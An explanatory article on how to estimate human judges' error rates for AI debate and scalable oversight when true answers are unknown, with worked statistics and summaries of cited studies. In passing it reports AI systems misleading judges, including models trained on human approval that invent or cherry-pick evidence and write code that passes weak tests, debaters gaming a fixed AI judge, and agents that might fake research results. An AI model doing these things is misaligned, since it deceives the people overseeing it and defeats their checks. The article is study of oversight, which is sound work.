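# Measuring how often human judges are wrong when the right answers are not known

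## Why the error rate of a human judge is hard to know

The error rate of a human judge is the share of questions, drawn from a stated population, that the judge answers wrongly. Examiners usually measure it by comparing the judge's answers with the correct ones. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems rely on people answering hard questions correctly most of the time, but many of those questions have no known correct answers to compare with. Anyone who wants to argue that such a system is safe still needs a figure for the error rate, or at least an upper bound on it.

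### Debate and the human oracle

The dependence on human judges is easiest to see in debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Researchers class debate as a method of scalable oversight, a way to give accurate feedback to AI systems whose work people cannot readily check. In an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller now only has to decide whether the point about the passport holds, instead of comparing the two destinations in every respect.

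More elaborate versions repeat this narrowing many times. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which a debater called Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, her opponent Bob picks one to contest, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge directly. Suppose Alice's claim is true only if most of the published papers in some field are sound and support it, and she says that two thirds of them do. If no more than half actually do, she has misreported at least a sixth of the papers. When Bob picks at random from the papers she counts as sound and supportive, his chance of picking a misreported one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, so a handful of repetitions will probably expose her.

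That calculation holds only if the person who reads Bob's paper judges it correctly. If she accepts half of the bad papers, his chance drops to one in eight. The problem is worse when the margin is thin. If Alice had claimed 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single wrong judgment could reverse the result. Li and colleagues let Bob win outright by showing that her argument is that fragile.

Debate is attractive because the human judge does very little of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For any function that a circuit of size s can compute, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a circuit of size one million. A great deal of machine reasoning can therefore depend on a few human judgments.

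Theorists model the person at the end of this process as an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers any question it receives. A human oracle is a human judge, or a fixed procedure that humans carry out (such as a vote among five reviewers), that a larger process can query for answers. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment this way.

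An oracle in a theorem can be right by stipulation, and people are not. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, therefore writes the human oracle as

H : X → ΔY

where X is the set of possible questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. The distribution is there because people are inconsistent: the same judge may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday. Debate in this picture is a shortcut to the result of a much larger computation, M, which would consult the oracle throughout the tree of arguments and which nobody can afford to run. The shortcut is worth taking only if M would give a safe answer when it consults H, errors included. Irving thinks this asks a lot of M, and he proposes an explicit assumption about the errors: H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn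 from μ.

Here μ is the question distribution, the population of questions together with how often each comes up. Writing t(x) for the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the judge, the error rate is

e = Pr[ y ≠ t(x) ], with x drawn from μ and y drawn from H(x)

and the assumption is that e ≤ ε. The error rate e is a fact about the judge. The error bound ε is a number that the designer of the protocol picks, and the trouble starts when nobody can compare the two.

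Irving's assumption concerns errors whose location nobody knows, because designers can hope to handle known weak spots by other means. He builds an error rate ε into the rules by letting Bob overwrite the oracle's answers on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the question distribution μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every such choice. Setting ε below the judges' real error rate gives less protection than the rule is meant to give, and setting it too high leaves honest debaters few arguments that can survive. The choice of μ matters just as much, since trained debaters may steer the judge towards an induced distribution of questions quite unlike the natural one people ordinarily meet.

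*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which presents a proof system with a "rewindable" prover, still uses this assumption. It requires that a computation's output stay the same when up to an ε-fraction of the oracle's answers change.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that a result should not flip when a few human answers change, because human judgment is already error-prone and a result that fragile means little. It suggests that many tasks could be made robust in this way through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

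### Random and systematic error

Averaging the answers of several people reduces random error, which varies between attempts or between judges, but not systematic error, which recurs on the same kind of question.

Suppose judges must decide whether a study's data support its conclusion. In 90% of the studies, the judges' only mistake is misreading a table, which each does one time in five, independently of the others. In the other 10%, the study's author searched hundreds of subgroups and reported the most striking result. Four in five judges have never learned to look for this, so they approve the study. The chance that a majority vote is wrong is then as follows.

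| Judges voting | Studies with a risk of slips | Studies with the subgroup trap | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10.0% |

Enlarging the panel almost eliminates the slips, but a trap that fools most judges then fools practically every panel. The overall error rate settles at 10%, and adding more judges won't lower it. Irving and Askell explain the general pattern with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on voting, which shows that taking a majority improves weakly good judgments and makes weakly bad ones worse. The table also shows why an error rate describes a procedure rather than a person. "One judge, asked once" and "the majority of 25" are different oracles, with error rates of 26% and 10% on the same studies.

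Human judges can make the same mistakes as one another for many reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues single out the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, pointed out that tiredness or haste may produce fairly random mistakes, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a direction that someone else has chosen.

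AI training can make the systematic part worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval selects for work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those the judges are least likely to catch. In the example above, a system trained this way would drift towards subgroup searches, and the trap would soon make up far more than a tenth of what the judges see.

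### Human input in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The developer uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument then has to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers, that it will keep doing so during deployment, and that the few remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

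The human judges enter at the step from good play to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues cannot check the agent's answers against ground truth, since the inability to do so is their reason for using debate. They argue instead that debate approximates the huge computation M, and that M's outputs are mostly true. M consults simulated human judges, which leaves two things to show about its inputs: that the simulation stays close to the humans, and that the humans' own answers have bounded systematic error with respect to reality. Random errors, they expect, will wash out over the course of training. (They use the letter ε for the error rate of the deployed agent, which is a different quantity from Irving's bound on the judges.)

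For evidence on the human side they suggest trial debates, and they record three doubts about what such trials could establish.

Error rates measured where answers can be verified may not carry over to other domains. In mathematics, an experimenter can compare judges' verdicts with proofs, but judges who are rarely wrong about mathematics may still often be wrong about whether an experiment provides evidence of an AI system's honesty. Irving and Askell listed whether judging ability transfers between domains as an open question. They said that skill at evaluating arguments might transfer even where expertise does not.

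When no proof or measurement is available, the developer can check whether human judgments look reasonable and whether they show biases that psychologists have described. Passing these checks does not rule out biases that nobody has described yet, and the people doing the checking may well share those biases.

Nobody knows how low the judges' systematic error needs to be, so even a perfect measurement of it would not tell the developer whether it was low enough. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and errs on 0.5% of them, it makes ten bad ones on average, and the developer can then ask whether ten could do serious damage. Working out the agent's error rate from the judges' is harder, and the sketch leaves that step open.

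Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the case. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the sketch, write that existing protocols assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask, but that experts are likely to disagree on some subtasks. Their example is the question of how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model is to whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Splitting up a problem still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

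### Checking ε without the answers

Irving had asked for assumptions about humans that are "verifiable via experiment". Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long commented on AI alignment, replied under Irving's post that he could not see how ε could meet that standard. For many of the questions one would want to ask the human oracle, there are no known true answers to compare the human's answers with, so it is unclear how anyone would choose a value for ε.

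Dai raised a second worry, which would remain even if the error rate were known exactly. In his analogy, the human is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The oracle's answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob could change them all and stay well within his allowance. Dai was unsure how far the analogy applies to human judges. If it does apply, a judge who is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong about everything that matters to one decision.

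Irving's reply to the first question offered two approaches. In some cases, people can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams with greater expertise and more time. If that is possible, and if one knows μ (which he calls hard), comparing the team's answers with an ordinary judge's gives "some purchase" on ε, because wherever they differ, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison can't detect mistakes that both make, and an expensive team could fall into the subgroup trap too. His other approach is to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then ease it back. Irving says this option "isn't amazing", and it gives the protocol a workable setting without estimating anyone's error rate.

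Irving and Askell noted in 2019 that researchers want debate for problems with no other source of truth, because if they had such a source they would train AI systems on it directly. Without one, however, they cannot check whether a debate ended in the right answer. Irving and Askell's workaround was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. They expected the challenge to grow as the questions became more complex and more value-laden.

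### Known, unknown and disputed answers

How much force Dai's objection has depends on who, if anyone, holds the answer to the question in front of the judge.

Sometimes an expert or an experimenter knows the right answer and only the judge does not. Irving and Askell ran informal debates like this in theoretical computer science, including one on whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. After that debate, a layperson judged the lying debater to be the honest one because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. The experimenters could recognise the error because the field had an agreed answer. In such cases experimenters can mark a judge's verdicts against the known answer, so Dai's objection does not apply.

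Other questions have a correct answer that nobody yet knows. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists accepted, as a case where expert judgment was wrong across a whole field. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would have agreed that the aether existed, and more time to confer would probably not have helped. The panel had an error rate because the question had a correct answer, but no one alive then could have computed it. Dai's objection applies in full to questions of this type. AISI assumes such questions when it stipulates that an AI system's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if no one can discern it immediately.

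For other questions, people dispute whether there is a correct answer at all. In discussing human input to AI alignment, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues concede that "accuracy" may be a misleading word for human values, since humans are by definition the source of information about them. Irving and Askell look to the answer a person would give with full knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as a standard, but they expect some disagreements to persist even then. Until someone sets a standard, t(x) in the formula is undefined, so e has no value to estimate. Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their agent to conceptual and empirical questions and excluding value judgments.

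Experts may disagree because they dispute a fact that later evidence will decide, or because they apply different standards. Their disagreement alone does not show which, so anyone estimating an error rate has to sort the questions into these two kinds before any percentage means much.

When nobody knows the answers to the questions, the judge's error rate e has to be estimated from indirect evidence, and the order of the steps matters. The experimenter first chooses the questions and specifies the judge, since e has no meaning without both. The next step is to test the judge on seed questions, whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The experimenter then compares the judge with a reference procedure that takes more effort, such as an expert team or a longer deliberation, and allows for that procedure's own errors. Disagreement among ordinary judges gives further evidence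 about random error, but the experimenter also has to probe for systematic errors that agreement hides. Finally, the experimenter combines the results into a bound on e and compares it with the ε that the safety argument assumes.

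## Choosing the questions and specifying the judge

A human oracle's error rate depends on the questions and the working conditions. A radiologist might misread one scan in a hundred at a screening clinic, where nearly everyone is healthy, and one in ten at a hospital that receives other doctors' puzzling cases. Anyone who quotes an error rate therefore has to specify both the questions and the conditions.

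### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

Irving distinguishes two populations of questions that μ in the error bound could stand for. The natural distribution is the mix of questions that people ordinarily receive. The induced distribution is the mix that reaches the judge at the end of debates between trained debaters who play well. In the worst case, most questions in the induced distribution fall within the small fraction ε of the natural distribution on which the safety argument allows for judge error.

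Suppose judges get every question in one topic wrong and all other questions right. If that topic makes up 1% of ordinary questions, their error rate on ordinary questions is 1%. Trained debaters then discover that dishonest claims survive in that topic, and they start drawing 40% of their questions from it. The judges' error rate rises to 40%, although their skills have not changed. An evaluator who tested them on ordinary questions would correctly report 1%, but that figure would be useless for estimating how often they err in the debates.

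A safety argument about debate therefore needs the error rate on the induced distribution. Experimenters can sample this distribution directly by running the trained debaters, recording every question that reaches the judge, and drawing from the record at random. Irving points out that this means developers always know the induced distribution, whereas they may not know the natural one. To sample the natural distribution, someone has to decide whose ordinary questions count and then find a record of them.

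However, the record exists only after training, and further training may change it. The record also contains questions without answers. Irving says that under either distribution, it remains an assumption that the judges are right on all but a fraction ε of questions.

### The k-fold bound

Sometimes the only evidence about judges comes from ordinary questions, such as an archive of old reviews. Experimenters can carry it over to the debaters' questions if they can limit how far the debaters shift the mix. Let μ(x) be the natural frequency of question x, ν(x) its frequency among the debaters' questions, and p(x) the judge's chance of getting it wrong. If no kind of question becomes more than k times as frequent, then ν(x) ≤ k·μ(x) for every x, and

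error rate under ν = Σ ν(x)·p(x) ≤ k · Σ μ(x)·p(x) = k · (error rate under μ)

So the error rate rises at most k-fold. In the example k is 40, and the error rate rises by the full factor of 40 because the debaters multiplied exactly the questions that the judges always get wrong.

Learning theorists call this same condition smoothness. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), an adversary chooses each new distribution after seeing the previous rounds, but cannot give any set of cases more than 1/σ times its weight under the uniform distribution. Here 1/σ corresponds to k. The results extend to any other base distribution, provided it is known.

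The bound is demanding in practice. With k at 40, it guarantees an error rate below 5% on the debaters' questions only if the ordinary error rate is below 0.125%. If the debaters invent a kind of question that people never ordinarily meet, no finite k covers it.

k is also hard to estimate, because the condition applies to every kind of question, including kinds nobody has thought to list. Suppose statistics makes up 10% of ordinary questions and 20% of the debaters' questions, so that k appears to be 2. Within statistics, questions about subgroup searches may have risen from 0.1% of all questions to 10%, a factor of 100. Sorting the questions more finely can raise the estimate of k but never lower it.

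The derivation also assumes that p(x) stays the same when the mix changes, which may not be true for human judges. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, cites evidence that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If half the claims in a test are false but only 2% are false in real use, judges will probably miss a larger share of the false ones in real use. The overall error rate can hide this completely, because a judge who approves everything in real use would be wrong only 2% of the time. Experimenters should keep the proportion of false claims close to that in real use, and report errors on true and false claims separately.

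### What the halting-oracle analogy shows

Wei Dai's analogy, a debate about whether one computer program will eventually stop, is an extreme case of a large k. The programs relevant to that one have almost no weight in a uniform distribution over all programs, but nearly all the questions in the debate are about them. With k this large, kε exceeds 1 for any realistic ε, so the bound rules nothing out, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

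Dai asked whether Bob sees the question before choosing which answers to overwrite. In the version of the protocol that Irving spells out, he does. The debate begins with the question, and a frozen copy of Bob then decides which answers to reject.

Measuring errors on the induced distribution reduces but does not eliminate the risk that judges are wrong about everything that matters to one decision. Over 10,000 debates of equal length, an error rate ε of 0.1% still allows every human judgment to be wrong in ten of them. A developer might tolerate that in debates about routine experiments. But if one of the ten is about whether to release a dangerous system, the developer needs a separate error rate for the questions on which that decision depends.

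But Bob's power to rewrite answers models the worst case, and the analogy gives no evidence that real judges' errors are concentrated where they do the most harm. Questions for people may also be less isolated than Dai's programs. In a debate about a published study, the raw data, the sample size and a later replication may all bear on the same point, so Alice can still win if Bob rewrites the answer about one of them.

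### Where errors fall after training for approval

Bowkis and colleagues describe an effect in which training for approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be.

A system's work might contain 100 mistakes, 90 obvious and 10 subtle. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, they miss 18 in total. If training then removes the same share of each kind of mistake that reviewers catch, nine obvious and nine subtle mistakes remain. The system now makes far fewer mistakes, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from 18% to about 50%. Another round of the same training would raise it to 82%.

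Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Their example is a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so lets the model under test discover what the test is for. They also expect reviewers to hurry when AI systems produce a lot of research quickly.

Their case is mostly an argument from first principles, but experiments support the part about approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that human raters are likely to approve. Paid evaluators then judged the models' answers, from before and after training, to questions about a long passage and to programming problems. Both tasks had known answers.

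| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the reading task, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tend to write. Both models had only seven billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not be the same in current systems.

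In these results, training changed the AI system's answers and arguments, while the underlying problems and the time limits stayed the same. Each question that an experimenter samples therefore has to include the AI system's answer and argument, as the judge will read them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a stronger AI model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge that stayed fixed. The judge's verdicts became less and less accurate, and the reward kept rising as the solutions got worse. When a second player, the critic, argued against each solution, the judge's performance held steady for much longer, but only if the critic's arguments had a length limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this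 kind of exploitation is probably the default result of debate training.

Human judges may behave differently from that model. Still, an unchanging judge became less accurate because the material it judged changed, and a single test early in training would have missed this. Experimenters should draw a fresh sample whenever the debaters train further or the rules of the debate change.

Answers can become harder to judge even without any pressure to persuade. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 AI verifiers with 15 AI answer generators. The more capable generators made fewer surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and their wrong answers were harder for the verifiers to detect.

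Developers also can't use people's satisfaction as a substitute for their accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran user studies with about 400 participants, giving the same AI model different instructions. When told to put accuracy before agreement, the model kept to the truth under repeated challenge 81.9% of the time on a standard test, compared with 59.6% with no special instructions. Yet participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. The researchers set these behaviours by prompt, so the study is evidence of what users would reward, but only indirect evidence of what training on their ratings would produce.

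### Drawing the sample

The basic plan is to draw questions at random from the record of what the current debaters bring to the judge. The experimenter then divides them into strata, or groups, by topic and difficulty so that rare but important groups get enough questions. Someone other than the judges under test should rate the difficulty beforehand, because a rating based on those judges' mistakes would be circular.

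Oversampling a group is harmless if the experimenter later weights it by its real share. Suppose hard questions make up 20% of the record, and the judges err on 30 of 300 hard questions and 3 of 300 easy ones. The error rate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

and not the 5.5% that comes from pooling all 600. If hard questions later grow to 60% of the record, the same results give 6.4% without a new test. That shortcut is safe only while the questions inside each group stay alike, and after approval training they may not.

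Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, recommends drawing test cases at random from the population in which a system will be used, and keeping those on which experts disagree. Experimenters are often tempted to drop the disputed cases because they are the hardest to mark, but Lehner writes that restricting the test to cases with high agreement would almost certainly leave an unrepresentative set of relatively easy ones.

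Suppose experts agree on 800 of 1,000 questions and the judge gets 24 of those wrong. Dropping the other 200 gives an error rate of 3%, but the judge might be wrong on none or all of them, so the error rate on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2.4% to 22.4%. Comparing the judge's answers with those of a better-resourced procedure may narrow this range later. If a question has no correct answer because people dispute the standard itself, the experimenter should exclude it from μ, using a rule written down before the test.

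The number of questions depends on how small an error rate the safety argument needs. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the relevant formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. A judge with error rate e answers n independent questions without a mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which this probability falls to 5%, which is

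e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Applied to seed questions, whose answers the experimenter already knows, it gives these bounds.

| Seed questions answered without error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One mistake in 300 questions raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three mistakes raise it to about 2.6%. The shortcut 3/n is known in drug safety as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also applies to subgroups of patients, with n as the size of the subgroup. An experimenter who wants a 1% bound in each of ten strata therefore needs about 300 questions per stratum, or 3,000 in total, with no mistakes on any of them.

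The formula also requires independent draws. Suppose the 300 questions come from 30 debates, ten from each, and a judge who misunderstands a debate gets all ten wrong. The sample then contains about as much information as 30 independent questions, and the bound is closer to 9.5% than 1%. Similarly, testing one judge 300 times gives little information about colleagues who may later do the same job. If several people will serve as judges, the experimenter should sample judges as well as questions.

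### Specifying the judge

The human oracle is a procedure, so it has to be described fully enough for someone else to run it. The description should cover the judges' expertise, training, time, tools, AI help and pay, and whether they may decline to answer. Changing any of these creates a different oracle, so the old error rate no longer applies.

Specifying judges' expertise means stating what qualifications they need and how the experimenter picks them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on biological tasks, compares them with people who had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least two years of Python programming. If the experimenter picks judges for their high test scores, those scores will tend to understate how often the judges err. Suppose 50 candidates each err on 10% of questions and each answers 20. About six will make no mistakes by luck.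 A team that hires those six and reports their score will claim an error rate of zero when the real one is still 10%. The team has to test them again on new questions to estimate the real rate.

Training includes any practice or preparation just before the task. For *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on designing experiments, the organisers paid 24 researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. An error rate measured after that much reading describes only people who have done it. Likewise, judges who have just had a lesson on subgroup searches will do better on them than later judges, unless the later judges get the lesson too.

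*TasteVal* also shows why the specification should include the rule for combining answers. It had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the human score, whereas *ABC-Bench* used the average. If two judges each err independently on 20% of questions, both will be wrong on only 4%. But nobody can pick the right answer from the pair without already knowing it, so 4% isn't the error rate of any procedure that could serve as an oracle, such as a vote.

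Judges need the same number of minutes per question and the same tools as they would have in real use. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and let them run the program on their own test cases. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires any report with a human baseline to state at least the time allowed and the resources available. This is meant to guard against poorly supported participants, who make people look less capable than they are and so overstate the risk from an AI model. When people are the safeguard, the dangerous mistake is instead to test them under better conditions than they will have at work, because their error rate will then look too low.

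AI help can raise or lower judges' error rate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against a source document. With explanations written by a language model, people worked faster than with the document alone, but they relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. An experimenter who bars outside AI help has to enforce the ban, as *ABC-Bench* did by using screenshots of participants' work and comparing their submissions with AI models' answers.

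The debate is a form of AI help, so its format belongs in the specification too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. Judges were wrong 58.7% of the time before reading a debate and 42.4% afterward. Their error rate did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. In another experiment, a confidence-weighted vote after the debate had an error rate of 34.7%. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. This helps show whether debate changes minds, but it also means that none of these percentages estimates how often people are wrong about technology in general.

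Pay affects both how hard judges try and how they report doubt. For programming questions, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 for a correct verdict and $2 for a wrong one, and "unsure" paid $2. A judge who is right with probability p therefore expects 1 + 8p dollars from claiming certainty and 2 + 2p from claiming 75%. Claiming certainty pays more whenever p is above one in six, so even a judge with a 50% chance of being right earns more on average that way. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a probability.

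A judge who may decline to answer can have a much lower error rate without knowing any more. Suppose she declines 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 16 of the other 800 wrong, for an error rate of 2%. If she had to answer all 1,000 and guessed right on half of the 200, her error rate would be 11.6%. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, found this problem in tests of forensic examiners, such as those who compare fingerprints or firearms. Examiners often skip items or choose an answer equivalent to "don't know", and the studies' statistical analyses don't account for it. In a debate, the designer also has to decide what happens when the judge declines. If the debater making the claim loses the point, honest claims will fail whenever the judge is unsure, and if that debater wins it, a dishonest one has a reason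 to make the judge unsure.

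## Testing judges on questions with known answers

An experimenter can count a judge's mistakes directly on seed questions, which have known answers. But this gives the error rate only for those questions, and a safety argument requires the error rate on questions that nobody has answered. How useful the test is therefore depends mostly on where the seed questions come from.

### Where seed questions come from

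The easiest way to make a seed question is to hide something from the judge. In a game from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on the hidden picture and, at the end, one pixel from each debater. Any photograph of a cat or a dog works, so there is no shortage of questions, and the answer key is rarely wrong. But these questions are hard only because the picture is hidden, whereas someone checking an AI system's research may have the whole document and still not understand it.

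Specialists can settle many questions that laypeople cannot, such as whether a court would admit a piece of evidence. A layperson judging such a question can have all the documents and still lack the skill to decide, which is closer to the position of a person supervising a more capable AI system. These questions cost more because specialists have to write and check them. Irving and Askell also warn that a field's agreed answer is only approximately true.

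For other questions, the answer becomes known only after the judge has replied. For example, a forecaster predicts whether an event will happen by a certain date, and the experimenter marks the forecast once that date has passed. Open mathematical conjectures can be used in the same way. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) collected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They ask AI systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An experimenter could show judges a debate about such a conjecture now and mark their verdicts when a checked proof appears. Nobody can leak the answer before then, but the wait may last years, and the experimenter can mark only the questions that somebody resolves.

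### What makes a useful test question

Irving and Askell give nine criteria for the questions in a debate experiment. The experimenters must know the true answer, which rules out the hardest questions, and the false answer must be plausible, which rules out the easiest. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise she could answer the question herself. The full argument for the true answer must be too long for one debater to write out, or the judge could read it and ignore the opponent. The judge also needs some facts that she can check, so she couldn't judge a debate about which side a coin landed on if only the debaters saw it.

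Only the arguments should give the liar away. In the cat-and-dog game, a judge can ask both players to name as many details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. A human liar struggles to do this as quickly as the honest player, but an AI system might lie as fast as it tells the truth. Experimenters also need enough questions, judges and debaters to get a statistically significant result. Ideally the tasks are realistic, and some may test for a known bias, such as racial prejudice or difficulty reasoning about probabilities.

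Irving and Askell wrote these criteria to find out whether honest debaters win. An experimenter measuring an error rate has to apply them carefully, because they change the mix of questions. Suppose a third of real questions have an obviously false alternative, and judges never get those wrong. Leaving them out of the test would make the measured error rate one and a half times the real one. If liars give themselves away during the test, the measured rate will be too low.

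### What debate experiments have measured

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, could read the story and argued for different answers. A software tool marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time.

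In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with two AI debaters or a single adviser, and then answered again.

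| Experiment | Judges' error rate without AI help | Judges' error rate with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 40% | 12% |
| Khan and colleagues, single adviser | 40% | 22% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 36.8% | 29.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 38.6% | 40.0% |

Debate removed 70% of the errors about hidden stories but less than a fifth of the errors about COVID-19. The verified quotations probably explain part of the gap, since a single line from the story could settle a question. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of the debates that judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually a poor choice of quotation. The 12% error rate is therefore specific to those judges and debaters, and better debaters might lower it.

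Debate looks good next to a single adviser partly because the single adviser helps judges so little. When an adviser in the COVID-19 experiment argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge ended up wrong in 51% of sessions. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that beating such an adviser shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half of the time.

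They also object to evaluating an oversight method by its judges' accuracy. When they let an AI model choose its own answers to school mathematics problems, it chose correctly over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything the model said would have an error rate below 10% while providing no oversight, and her error rate would rise as soon as the model started lying. Reporting error rates separately for right and wrong answers would show that she accepted every wrong answer.

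Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different score, which measures how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood. If a judge gives the system's answer 80% probability when it argues for the truth and 60% when it argues for a falsehood, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The trusting judge scores zero, because she finds the system equally persuasive either way. Debate scored highest in a small trial with 100 questions and an AI judge. The score still requires an answer key, and it assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that lies of its own accord.

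### When judges already know some of the answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could question an AI model did better than people alone or the model alone. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not.

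That strategy can produce impressive results without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses on the rest, which gives her an error rate of 45%. The model's error rate is 30% on every kind of question. If she defers to the model whenever she doesn't know the answer, the pair's error rate is 0.6 × 30%, or 18%. On a set of questions where she knows none of the answers, the pair's error rate is 30%, the same as the model's alone.

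The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People may also send more messages when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern did not appear in a reading task, but participants had no time to read the whole story, so few could have known the answers. Recchia and colleagues say only that deferring likely contributed to the earlier success.

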